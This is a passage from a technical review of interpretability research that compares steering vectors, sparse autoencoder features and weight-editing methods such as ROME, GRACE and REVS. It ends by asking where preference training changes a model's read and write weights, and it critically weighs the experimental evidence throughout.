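where d_perp is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to d_detect. They chose an angle of 15 degrees after a trial with 20 invented and 20 real entities, then tested it on 115 new questions. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent for plausible ones, such as a made-up treaty. Only one of the 55 real questions led to a false refusal.

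The intervention clearly worked, but it isn't clear that the rotation contributed. In the first trial, the unrotated direction produced refusals on 17 of the 20 invented entities and the rotated one on 18. Every angle from 0 to 90 degrees produced between 16 and 18 refusals. On the new questions, the rotated direction was compared only with no steering, so the result can't separate the effect of rotating the vector from the effect of adding it.

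### One vector for both roles

Galeone and colleagues contrast this with a case where one direction both detects and controls a behaviour. When asked for JSON, Gemma 2-2B-it always wrapped its output in code-block markers. They subtracted the marker's unembedding row from the opening brace's. Adding the resulting vector at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers on every test query and left valid JSON, while none of 100 random directions did so. The residual stream's dot product with this vector also showed whether the model was about to use the markers.

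Some of this agreement follows from the construction. At the last layer, the difference between two tokens' unembedding rows measures the log-odds between them. Because the behaviour was the choice between these two tokens, this vector detects the behaviour by definition, and adding it directly raises the log-odds of the preferred token over the other.

Galeone and colleagues built a detecting direction for output format from the stream itself and found that it was nearly perpendicular to the vector that controlled the format. The cosine between the stream-derived detecting direction and the controlling direction was therefore close to zero for both behaviours, although only one was easy to steer. They conclude that this cosine does not predict steerability. The behaviour of other models is consistent with this. Llama 3.2-1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about an invented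 entity without steering, while Gemma had a cosine of 0.12 and answered most of them.

They also propose testing whether the direction that steers a behaviour detects it. The format vector was a nearly perfect detector, while the refusal direction ranked pairs of invented and real entities correctly only about 70 percent of the time. This test seems more promising than measuring an angle because it uses the model's activations, but two behaviours are too few to establish it.

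Language is a more thoroughly tested example of a single direction that both detects a concept and changes behaviour. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found the principal components (the main axes of variation) of the residual stream at the end of parallel sentences in two languages, and kept the one that best separated the languages. Adding this axis to the stream switched the output language in models from four families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In Qwen 3.5-2B at layer 18, it produced text in which 99.4 percent of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7 percent for a random vector of the same length.

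Using a principal component may have helped, because Haufe and colleagues' conversion from filter to pattern leaves its direction unchanged, so the same direction serves for both reading and writing. In Qwen 3.5-2B, the principal component also succeeded more often than the mean difference at equal size, at 24.5 versus 11.2 percent from English to Chinese and 47.5 versus 25.2 percent from Chinese to English. But Srivastav compared them in only one model, and the principal component wasn't necessarily the best possible detector.

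The effects depended strongly on the layer and strength of the intervention. Removing the axis from the residual stream in early or middle layers of Qwen 3.5-2B left Chinese output nearly unchanged, while removing it at the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89 to 18 percent. Later blocks may write the language signal back after an early removal. Moderate steering made the model reason in Chinese on 98 percent of 200 science questions and lowered its accuracy from 92 to 80.5 percent, mostly because it gave more answers in an invalid format. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers.

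### Autoencoder features that detect and features that promote

A sparse autoencoder feature chosen for what activates it may not change a model's behaviour when its decoder direction is used for steering. Galeone and colleagues steered with a feature that fired on 88 percent of the invented entities they used and none of the real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times didn't change how often the model refused.

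*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation for such failures. The paper scores each feature twice, starting from the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most under vocabulary projection.

- The input score is the share of the feature's strongest trigger tokens that appear in this list.
- The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model say one of these tokens. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified, then find the listed token that now ranks highest. Its probability p and rank r, with a vocabulary of V tokens, give (1 − r/V) p. The output score is the increase in this quantity over the unamplified run.

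Gemma-2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so rank hardly affects the output score for tokens near the top, and the score is close to a plain probability.

Among 100 random features per layer in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, those in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. Features in the last third showed the reverse, and features in the layers between had low scores on both. Few features scored high on both.

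Two features from the smaller model illustrate the difference. A layer 8 feature fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it had no relevant effect at moderate strength, but at high strength the model repeated "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text. A layer 22 feature promoted "hair" and had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. The later layers seem to have processed the first vector as information about the preceding word, while the second vector affected the next word more or less directly.

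Even a high output score doesn't rule out the first kind of effect. Some features with high scores on both measures made the model produce words that often follow the feature's top token. For example, a feature for "contact" led to repeated mentions of "lenses".

The input score measures detection only indirectly, because it compares the tokens that trigger a feature with the decoder's token list. A feature that clearly detects one thing and writes another therefore gets a low score. Both scores also depend on vocabulary projection, which is less reliable in the middle layers of a model, so the low scores there may partly reflect a poor token list rather than features with no clear role.

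### AxBench with and without filtering

Arad and colleagues used the output score to discard features before steering. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 percent of them and raised the number of promoted tokens in the generated text. The increase is unsurprising because the output score already measures whether the model outputs those tokens.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, is a more independent test. It contains 500 concepts for each of two layers of Gemma-2-9B-it, and each concept has an associated autoencoder feature. A language model rates the steered text from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. AxBench found that autoencoder features were poor steering vectors.

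| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned steering direction (AxBench) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference (AxBench) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder features (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, unfiltered (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

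Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered results with AxBench's original figures. Their own unfiltered run was already much better than AxBench's, perhaps because they sampled different instructions. Against that run, filtering raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and by 21 percent at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the apparent improvement was present before any filtering. Stricter filtering didn't always help, since raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 at layer 20 lowered the score from 0.373 to 0.338. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features fail the test, and the remaining concepts may be easier to steer towards, whereas the other methods were scored on all of them. The output score does seem to identify better steering features, but they don't match learned methods across the whole benchmark.

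Liu and colleagues later found similar limits to choosing features by when they fire. They examined four methods that rank features by how differently they activate on wanted and unwanted text, then steer with the top-ranked ones together. Adding more features eventually stopped helping and sometimes hurt. When they kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 51 to 150, some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100. Their remedy is to add features whose directions closely resemble those of the highest-ranked ones, because an autoencoder may split one concept over several features that fire at different rates. This raised success rates in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points.

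Yang and colleagues have since updated the AxBench comparison, testing 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. One method, which picks the autoencoder feature that best detects the concept, raised the combined score by less than 0.1 in the smaller model. Several newer methods that learn an intervention by training beat prompting on AxBench's measure. But the researchers also tracked eleven side effects, including losses in knowledge, mathematics and resistance to harmful requests. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without causing larger side effects on average.

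## Editing experiments on keys and values

Researchers who want to change a model permanently edit its weights, which probes and steering vectors leave unchanged. Several of the best-known editing methods change only what a layer writes. Others add a new component with its own read side and write side.

### A second meaning of "key"

A neuron's key vector consists of its input weights. Much of the literature on weight editing uses "key" for something else. Let a be the list of all the activations in an MLP layer, and let W be the layer's output matrix, whose columns are the neurons' value vectors. The layer then adds this to the stream:

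W a = Σ a_i v_i

In the per-neuron view, the sum blends many stored entries. In the whole-matrix view, the activation vector a is a single key and W a is its value, so W acts as a lookup table from activation vectors to outputs. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) describe both views in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* and point out that the second has infinitely many keys, since any activation vector can be one.

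A per-neuron key is a weight, so it can be edited, whereas a whole-matrix key is the activation vector that the read weights produce on a particular text. Editing only W can change the output for chosen activation vectors, but not which texts produce them.

### ROME's rank-one update

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) bases Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on the whole-matrix view. To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle, for example, ROME finds the activation vector a* that the name "Space Needle" produces in one MLP layer, and an output y* that would make the model answer "Paris". It then changes the weight matrix W so that W a* equals y*.

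Many matrices would meet that condition. To choose one, Meng and colleagues assume that W already stores a large set of pairs (a_j, y_j) as well as a matrix can, which means that it minimises the sum of the squared errors |W a_j − y_j|². Setting the derivative to zero gives

W C = Σ y_j a_jᵀ, where C = Σ a_j a_jᵀ

The edited matrix W′ should minimise the same error subject to W′a* = y*. The constraint adds a term with an unknown vector λ, a Lagrange multiplier:

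W′ C = Σ y_j a_jᵀ + λ a*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by the inverse of C leaves

W′ = W + λ (C⁻¹a*)ᵀ

and the constraint then fixes λ = (y* − W a*) / (a*ᵀC⁻¹a*).

Among the matrices that give the new output for a*, W′ changes the layer's outputs least over the Wikipedia sample used to compute C. This justifies the update even though transformers don't learn W by least squares.

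Write d for y* − W a*, the change that the edit makes to the subject's output. For any other activation vector a, the output changes by

s(a) d, where s(a) = (a*ᵀC⁻¹a) / (a*ᵀC⁻¹a*)

The change in the layer's output always lies along d, and s(a) sets its size. ROME does not change the read weights, so a given input to the layer produces the same neuron activations as before. The edit adds some multiple of d to each neuron's value vector.

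This makes ROME more selective than an edit to one value vector. Suppose a layer has two neurons that usually fire together, with C proportional to [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], and the subject activates only the first, so a* = (1, 0). C⁻¹a* is then proportional to (1, −0.9), and ROME adds d to the first value vector and −0.9d to the second. This changes the output by d for the subject, but by only 0.1d for an ordinary text with activations (1, 1). Adding d to the first value vector alone would change both outputs by d. C⁻¹a* is a filter in Haufe and colleagues' sense, applied to the layer's activations instead of to the stream. It can't separate two texts that produce the same activation vector, because that would require a change on the read side.

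Meng and colleagues computed a* by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random contexts. To find y*, they inserted a candidate vector as the layer's output at that token and optimised it until the model predicted the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model predicted after "Space Needle is a". The resulting vector depends on how all the later layers respond to it, and it need not resemble any of the layer's previous outputs.

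### What ROME achieved

Meng and colleagues tested ROME in 2022 on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements. They inserted 7,500 of these, one at a time, into GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). The first two columns of the table show how often the false answer became more probable than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit wasn't supposed to affect.

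| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Knowledge Neurons is also a write-side method. It selects a few neurons with a gradient-based score and adds scaled token embeddings to their value vectors. Its near failure shows that editing value vectors isn't enough by itself. But the two methods differ in which vectors they change and in what they add, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

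ROME's edits work in only one direction. Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", presumably because that prompt produces a different activation vector from the one the edit targets.

Later work found other problems. In one example from Benz and colleagues, unedited GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and a related token first appears among the top ten in the vocabulary projection at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changes the answer to "Germany", that token ranks first by layer 24. The edited fact therefore seems to bypass the model's usual process for recalling a birthplace, although this is a single case.

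A single edit can also ruin the whole model. Earlier studies had linked such collapses to one-token subjects at the start of a prompt, where the denominator a*ᵀC⁻¹a* in ROME's formula is so small that the update becomes far too large. Benz and colleagues reproduced this by editing the model to complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica". The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. Two other edits, one with a longer subject at the start and one with a one-token subject in the middle, did not cause this damage.

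Researchers are still building editors on the whole-matrix view. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces W with D W, where D removes every direction that the layer originally wrote for the unwanted facts. Because D acts on the output, the layer can't write along those directions on any text, whichever neurons fire. Each additional fact can remove one more direction from the layer's output, so this version suits only small numbers of facts.

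### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's token embeddings, which usually made the model lose the answer, and then restored original internal values to see which ones recovered the answer. In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers at the subject's last token raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs. ROME's edits also carried over best to paraphrases when they were made in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

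Those results were averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing effects predicted edit success for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly, and edited each one with ROME at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

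The 94.7 percent is less impressive than it looks because ROME achieved more than 96 percent of the maximum possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation was therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, another dataset and GPT-2 XL. They also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 percent of the variation. It helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer after noise was added to the subject, which is close to what tracing itself does.

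Hase and colleagues' explanation is that the stream accumulates information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override a fact stored at another. This is plausible because ROME optimises y* to be whatever output the later layers will turn into the new answer. They also note that swapping layers badly damages a transformer, which is a difficulty for their explanation because one might expect layers to be interchangeable if a fact could be stored at almost any of them.

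They still see tracing as a way to show where a representation carries information, but that is a different question from where a change in weights would work best. Sun and colleagues' Weight Patching results are consistent with this distinction, because the components that mattered most in activation patching were often not the ones whose weights produced the behaviour.

Later work suggests that noise in the tracing results may also weaken their correlation with edit success. Benz and colleagues traced the same fact under different wordings and got layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third wording. If such variation is common, one trace per fact is a poor estimate of where the fact is stored, and that alone would weaken the correlation, but Benz and colleagues give only a few examples. *Locating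 and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites the finding by Hase and colleagues as a reason to test edits directly, and applies ROME across the layers of Mamba and to three weight matrices within them.

Hase and colleagues edited different layers but made only write-side edits, since ROME changes the output matrix at whichever layer it edits. Their results show that the best layer for a write-side edit is hard to predict from tracing, but not whether editing the read weights at the traced layer would work better.

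### Editors with their own keys

If an editor adds a new neuron instead of changing an old one, its key determines which texts the correction affects and its value determines what the correction is. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, took this approach. Their method, T-Patcher, keeps the original weights and adds one neuron to the last MLP layer for each wrong token, with a key k_p, a bias b_p and a value v_p:

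new output = MLP(x) + f(k_p · x + b_p) v_p

The training objective has three parts. The model's ordinary loss pushes it towards the right answer, an activation loss makes the neuron fire on the text the model got wrong, and a memory loss keeps the neuron inactive on a stored sample of inputs from other texts. The activation and memory losses involve only the neuron's key and bias. Huang and colleagues chose the last layer because no later component can cancel the correction.

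They tested what happens without the memory loss. In a small question-answering model, after about 140 corrections on average, the results were as follows.

| Training of the new neurons | Rewordings answered correctly | Earlier corrections kept | Original accuracy kept on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the memory loss | 82% | 99% | 99.6% |
| Without it | 94% | 21% | 15.4% |
| With a penalty on changed outputs instead | 69% | 49% | 71.0% |

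Without the memory loss, the keys were too broad. The new neurons handled rewordings better, but they also fired on unrelated questions and added their corrections there. This comparison nearly isolates the read side, because the memory loss doesn't involve the value vector. However, the key and value train together, so removing the loss may also have changed the value. Penalising changes in the model's output worked less well than controlling the activation directly, apparently because the penalty tended to switch the new neurons off.

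Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, store corrections in a list attached to one layer. Each entry has a key, a radius and a value. "Key" has a third meaning here, the vector that entered the layer when the model processed the text it got wrong. When a new input falls within the radius of its nearest key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value, and otherwise the layer works normally.

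A GRACE entry responds only to inputs inside a ball, whereas a neuron fires on everything beyond a flat boundary. The entry writes its value at full strength throughout the ball, while a neuron's output grows with the strength of the match. When a new correction lands near an existing entry with the same answer, GRACE widens that entry's radius. If the answers differ, GRACE sets each entry's radius to half the distance between the two entries.

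In a small T5 question-answering model, GRACE made 1,000 corrections with 137 entries. The model's score on the corrected questions was 0.96 out of 1, and its score on its original task fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. When Hartvigsen and colleagues replaced the sharp cutoff with soft attention, which blends stored entries instead of choosing one, the two scores dropped to 0.27 and 0.25. In tests with 3,000 corrections, a small starting radius protected the original task best, but most corrections needed their own entry and carried over poorly to rewordings. A larger radius helped with rewordings but interfered more with unrelated questions.

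The right radius depends on the layer. GRACE's entries generalised best in the middle of the T5 model, where different wordings of a question seem to lie close together, and hardly at all in the last block. T-Patcher handled rewordings better in higher layers, so no single layer is best for a new key. Widening a key also can't make a model work out what follows from a correction. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing a model's answer about the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID wouldn't update its answer about the previous pandemic.

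### Rewriting the value vectors of existing neurons

The other option is to keep a neuron's activation and change what it writes. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) used this to stop Llama-3-8B from reproducing private information. For each of two rare tokens in a sensitive text, REVS selects strongly active neurons whose value vectors promote that token. It projects each value vector onto the vocabulary, lowers the token's score, and converts the scores back into a vector, repeating these steps until the token ranks low enough.

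Ashuach and colleagues scored each method out of 100 on how well it suppressed the target text and preserved other memorised texts. REVS scored 62 on email addresses and 44 on web addresses. The best alternative, a form of fine-tuning, scored 50 and 28. MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts and, like REVS, edits output matrices, scored 35 and 18. Editing write weights therefore doesn't guarantee good results, and much depends on which vectors change and how.

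Output Vector Editing, the method by Hakimi and colleagues, makes a similar change in one step. Let U be the unembedding, with one column u_w for each token, centred so that the columns average to zero. The vocabulary projection of a value vector v is then Uᵀv. To change token t's score by δ and leave the others alone, the method finds the change z to the value vector that minimises

|Uᵀz − δ e_t|²

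where e_t is 1 for token t and 0 for every other token. The solution is

z = δ (UUᵀ)⁻¹ u_t

UUᵀ is proportional to the covariance of the token vectors over the vocabulary, so z points in the direction that Park and colleagues' formula gives for turning a measuring direction into a steering direction. A single REVS step follows the same direction, except for how it handles the final normalisation. The two methods differ mainly in which value vectors they change, at which positions in the text, and by how much.

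OLMo-7B, the main test model, has 50,304 token scores but only 4,096 stream coordinates, so the edit can't change one score and leave all the others exactly as they were. The fraction of the requested change that it achieves is

c_t = u_tᵀ (UUᵀ)⁻¹ u_t

These fractions add up to 4,096 over the vocabulary, so they average about 0.08. Hakimi and colleagues try to reverse the neuron's contribution and make it 20 times as large. The neuron's actual contribution to the token's score after the edit is its original contribution multiplied by 1 − 21c_t. At c_t = 0.2 this is −3.2 times the original, so the neuron pushes strongly against the token. At c_t = 0.03 the neuron still promotes the token at 37 percent of its original strength. The results fit this calculation. When Hakimi and colleagues edited only one position in each passage, all 28 passages with a typical c_t below 0.05 could still be recovered,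 compared with 43 percent of those at 0.20 or above.

The experiments change the vector instead of silencing the neuron because a neuron usually contributes to several things, while a change along z mostly affects one token.

### Results on OLMo-7B

Hakimi and colleagues searched 10 million sentences from OLMo-7B's training data for passages that the model reproduces. Of 6,831 candidates, 634 passed a stricter test in which the model had to generate the next 20 tokens, at least approximately, from the opening alone. After editing the model, they counted a passage as recoverable if any of 21 generated continuations still closely matched the original.

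The main version of the method chooses which position in the passage to edit by estimating how much suppression each would give relative to the size of the weight change. It edits the best one and then scores the rest again, making at most five changes to value vectors. In the table, "same token lost" is the share of previously correct predictions of the edited tokens, in other texts, that became wrong. The last column measures how much predictions on random text changed, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence in thousandths.

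| Method | Recoverable | Average updates | Same token lost | Shift on random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output Vector Editing, one position | 63.56% | 2.8 | 7.11% | 0.27 |
| Zeroing the same neurons | 86.91% | 2.8 | 1.66% | 0.47 |
| Output Vector Editing, up to 5 updates | 24.45% | 5.0 | 19.31% | 0.43 |
| Zeroing the neurons it selected | 71.92% | 5.0 | 4.65% | 1.50 |
| Output Vector Editing, up to 20 updates | 2.05% | 19.4 | 53.34% | 2.32 |
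| REVS | 32.02% | 376.0 | 4.06% | 0.08 |

The comparison with zeroing is the cleanest because both methods act on the same neurons. Rewriting the neurons' value vectors suppressed far more passages than zeroing their contributions, and the five-update version disturbed random text less than a third as much. Rewriting did more damage than zeroing on other texts that required the same token, as one would expect from a value edit.

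The experiment still doesn't compare the write side with the read side, because zeroing isn't a change to either side alone. Zeroing also can't push against the token. In the five-update version, Hakimi and colleagues chose the neurons for rewriting, which favoured that edit. A fairer test of selectivity would match the two edits on how much they lower the target token's logit, then compare their side effects.

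The comparison between 24.45 and 32.02 percent is even weaker evidence about read-side versus write-side editing, since both methods edit value vectors. They differ in how they choose neurons and positions, and in how far they move each vector. Changing only the position, from the first suitable one to the most promising one, lowered the recoverable share from 63.72 to 50.00 percent with the same edit rule and limit of five updates. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with REVS doesn't isolate the edit rule. The evaluation also included 240 passages that they had used while developing their method.

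None of these experiments edits the key vectors of the same neurons. A direct test would change the keys just enough to silence the neurons on a memorised passage, rewrite the values in a second copy of the model, and compare the two edits at equal suppression of the passage. Based on the formula for one neuron, the key edit should do less damage than the value edit on texts where the same token is correct but the neurons activate differently, and more damage to whatever else those neurons contribute on the memorised passage.

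Hakimi and colleagues don't claim that their edits erase the underlying information. A more extensive test on 100 passages recovered more of the passages for every method.

### Repeated edits and other models

For the results above, Hakimi and colleagues restored the original weights after each passage. They also applied 100 edits to OLMo-7B one after another, in three different orders. After 50 edits with the five-update version, 92 percent of the passages were no longer reproduced by the model's most likely continuation, and perplexity had risen only from 16.6 to 17.9. After 100 edits, only 3.7 percent were recoverable, but perplexity ranged from 18.1 to 124.2 depending on the order. REVS left 26 percent recoverable, with perplexity below 19.2 in every order.

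After 100 passages, the five-update version had made far fewer changes than REVS but had moved the weights about four times as far. Nearly 44 percent of its updates in the main experiment were in the last layer, where they affect the logits directly.

Its advantage over REVS didn't carry over to the three other models.

| Model | Up to 5 updates | Up to 20 updates | REVS | Zeroing, one position |
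|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 90.24% | 84.39% | 36.10% | 97.56% |
| SmolLM-360M | 72.67% | 65.33% | 14.00% | 97.00% |
| Llama2-7B | 57.67% | 18.00% | 14.00% | 93.33% |

On OLMo-1B, rewriting at one position left 98.54 percent of passages recoverable, no better than zeroing the same neurons, partly because the method found no suitable neuron there for 43 percent of the passages. On Llama2-7B, REVS suppressed the most but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text, while Output Vector Editing left it almost unchanged. REVS's settings came from another model, and adjusting them to Llama's smaller vocabulary reduced the damage but didn't remove it.

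## Where preference training changes the weights

ROME and similar editors are designed to change only what a layer writes. Preference training, which trains a model to favour the responses people preferred over the ones they rejected, can change read weights, write weights or both. Ruscio and Thompson measured the directions of these changes. The first version of their paper, *Where Pretraining writes and Alignment reads* (Ruscio, Khedouri and Thompson, 2026), concluded that pretraining and preference training leave different traces in the weights. The later version interprets the measurements differently because ordinary text training turned out to leave the same pattern.

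### The gradient of a weight matrix

Take a matrix W that turns an input x into z = Wx, with vectors written as columns. Let δ be the upstream gradient, the derivative of the training loss with respect to z. A small change dW changes z by dW x, and so changes the loss by

δ · (dW x) = Σ δ_i dW_ij x_j

The derivative of the loss with respect to W_ij is therefore δ_i x_j, and the full gradient is the outer product δxᵀ. Over many tokens t, plain gradient descent with a small step size η changes W by

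ΔW = −η Σ δ_t x_tᵀ

Each row of ΔW is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each column is a weighted sum of the upstream gradients. For a new input x, the change adds −η Σ (x_t · x) δ_t to the output. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) interprets this as a memory that adds up the stored error signals, weighting each by the similarity between its training input and the new input.

Each matrix connects to the residual stream on only one side. A query or key matrix reads from the stream on its input side, so the stream directions in its update come from the stream vectors themselves. An output matrix writes to the stream on its output side, and the stream directions in its update come from the upstream gradients.

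Stream vectors in trained models vary much more along some directions than others. In six models that Ruscio and Thompson examined, 50 directions accounted for between 43 and 61 percent of the variance at a layer two thirds of the way up. Read weights should therefore tend to change along those directions whatever the training objective, although contributions from different inputs can cancel. If two inputs are (3, 1) and (3, −1) and both have an upstream gradient of 1, their contributions add up to (6, 0), which lies along the direction they share. If the upstream gradients are 1 and −1, the sum is (0, 2), because the contributions along the shared direction cancel.

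The upstream gradient at a write matrix depends more on the loss. When a model learns to predict the next token y, the gradient reaching the end of the stream is, ignoring normalisation,

δ = Σ p_w u_w − u_y

where p_w is the predicted probability of token w and u_w is its unembedding vector. A training step thus adds the correct token's vector to what the last layer writes and subtracts the average of the vectors the model was predicting. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, call the combined effect on an MLP layer "imprint and shift": the first matrix takes on copies of its inputs, and the second shifts towards the target token. They tested the second half by adding a multiple of the target token's vector to one output matrix of GPT-2 XL. This worked about as well as ROME on the edited prompt but carried over less well to paraphrases.

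### Measuring where a change points

Ruscio and Thompson use a measure called the relative subspace fraction. Choose k perpendicular unit vectors u_1, …, u_k in a stream with d dimensions. The share of a weight change that lies along them is

read matrix: Σ |ΔW u_i|² / |ΔW|²

write matrix: Σ |u_iᵀ ΔW|² / |ΔW|²

where |ΔW|² is the sum of the squared entries. A change with no preferred direction would have a share of k/d, so they divide by k/d to get a ratio in which 1 means chance.

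For example, suppose the stream has four dimensions and a read matrix changes by

[[2, 1, 1, 0], [0, 1, 0, 1]]

The squared entries add up to 8, and those in the first column add up to 4, so the share along the first coordinate is 0.5. The share expected by chance is 0.25, so the observed share is twice that.

The analysis used two sets of 50 directions. The main input directions are those along which a layer's inputs vary most on Wikipedia text. The prediction directions are those along which a change in the final residual stream moves the logits most.

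The ratio does not depend on the size of the change, so it can't show which matrices changed most. In Llama-3.2-3B, the value and output matrices scored about 20 times higher than the query and key matrices on a separate, per-parameter measure of gradient size under ordinary text training.

### Fourteen comparisons

Ruscio and Thompson subtracted the weights of seven base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from those of 14 fine-tuned versions. Seven of the versions count as supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Four had gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference. The other three used ORPO, which combines the supervised and preference steps. These are the average ratios:

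| Matrices | Main input directions | Prediction directions |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Attention and MLP output | 1.28 | 1.10 |

The headline contrast, 2.08 for reading against 1.10 for writing, compares different sets of directions. Along the main input directions alone, the figures are 2.08 for reading and 1.28 for writing, and along the prediction directions reading and writing do not differ. Value matrices and the MLP's gate and input matrices mostly fell between 1.1 and 1.6 along the main input directions.

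The 14 comparisons aren't independent. For the Tülu model, the query and key ratio was 2.17 after supervised tuning and 2.18 after DPO, because nearly all of the difference from the base model came from the supervised stage. Only two comparisons isolate preference training by subtracting the supervised model from the DPO model. In these, the query and key ratios were 2.08 for Tülu and 2.67 for OLMo-2, and the output matrices scored 1.15 and 1.29 along the prediction directions.

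The exact ratios also depend on how one estimates the input directions. For the same supervised Mistral-7B model, three runs on Wikipedia text gave 2.59, 2.22 and 1.77. The ratio stayed above 1 under every variation Ruscio and Thompson tried, which seems a safer finding than any particular number.

Even with a ratio of 2, most of the change lies outside the main input directions. At one layer of the supervised Llama-3.2-3B, the 50 main input directions made up 1.6 percent of the residual stream's dimensions and held 47.7 percent of the input variance, but they accounted for only 2.7 percent of the squared change in the query and key matrices. If the change had been proportional to the variance, their share would have been about 18 times as large.

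Part of the gap probably comes from the optimiser. Most language models are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's usual size and so evens out large and small entries. In small experiments with supervised tuning and DPO, the raw gradient put 0.71 times as much along the main input directions as the variance would predict, and Adam's step put 0.31 times as much. Ruscio and Thompson did not track this during training of the larger models.

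### The same pattern without alignment

Pythia-410M is a 24-layer model with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Its output matrices had a ratio of 1.00 along the prediction directions at step 16. The ratio rose to 2.52 by step 1,000 and fell to 1.30 by the end of training, at step 143,000. These ratios describe the whole matrices, not changes to them. The upstream gradients followed a similar course. The overlap between their 50 main directions and the prediction directions was about five times chance at step 1,000 and twice chance at the end. Write weights therefore seem to take on the prediction directions early, and later training adds little.

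The read-side pattern also appears late in pretraining. Between steps 128,000 and 143,000, the change in Pythia's query and key matrices had a ratio of 3.30 along the main input directions. This is higher than the average for the fine-tuned models, although Pythia was training on ordinary text prediction during those steps.

For a controlled comparison, Ruscio and Thompson gave the final Pythia checkpoint 64 steps of supervised tuning, then trained three copies for 128 steps each, one on Wikipedia text, one on preferred responses and one on preference pairs with DPO. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds. In all three kinds of training, changes to the query and key matrices favoured the main input directions, while changes to the output matrices stayed near chance along the prediction directions. The copy trained on Wikipedia had the strongest read-side pattern, perhaps because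 the text used to find the input directions came from the same source.

The pattern is therefore a sign of late training. It doesn't show that a model has been aligned, and it isn't evidence that preference training works by changing what attention heads detect. The experiment's weak point is the DPO copy, which hardly learned the preferences. Its margin between preferred and rejected responses improved on only 46 to 56 percent of held-out pairs.

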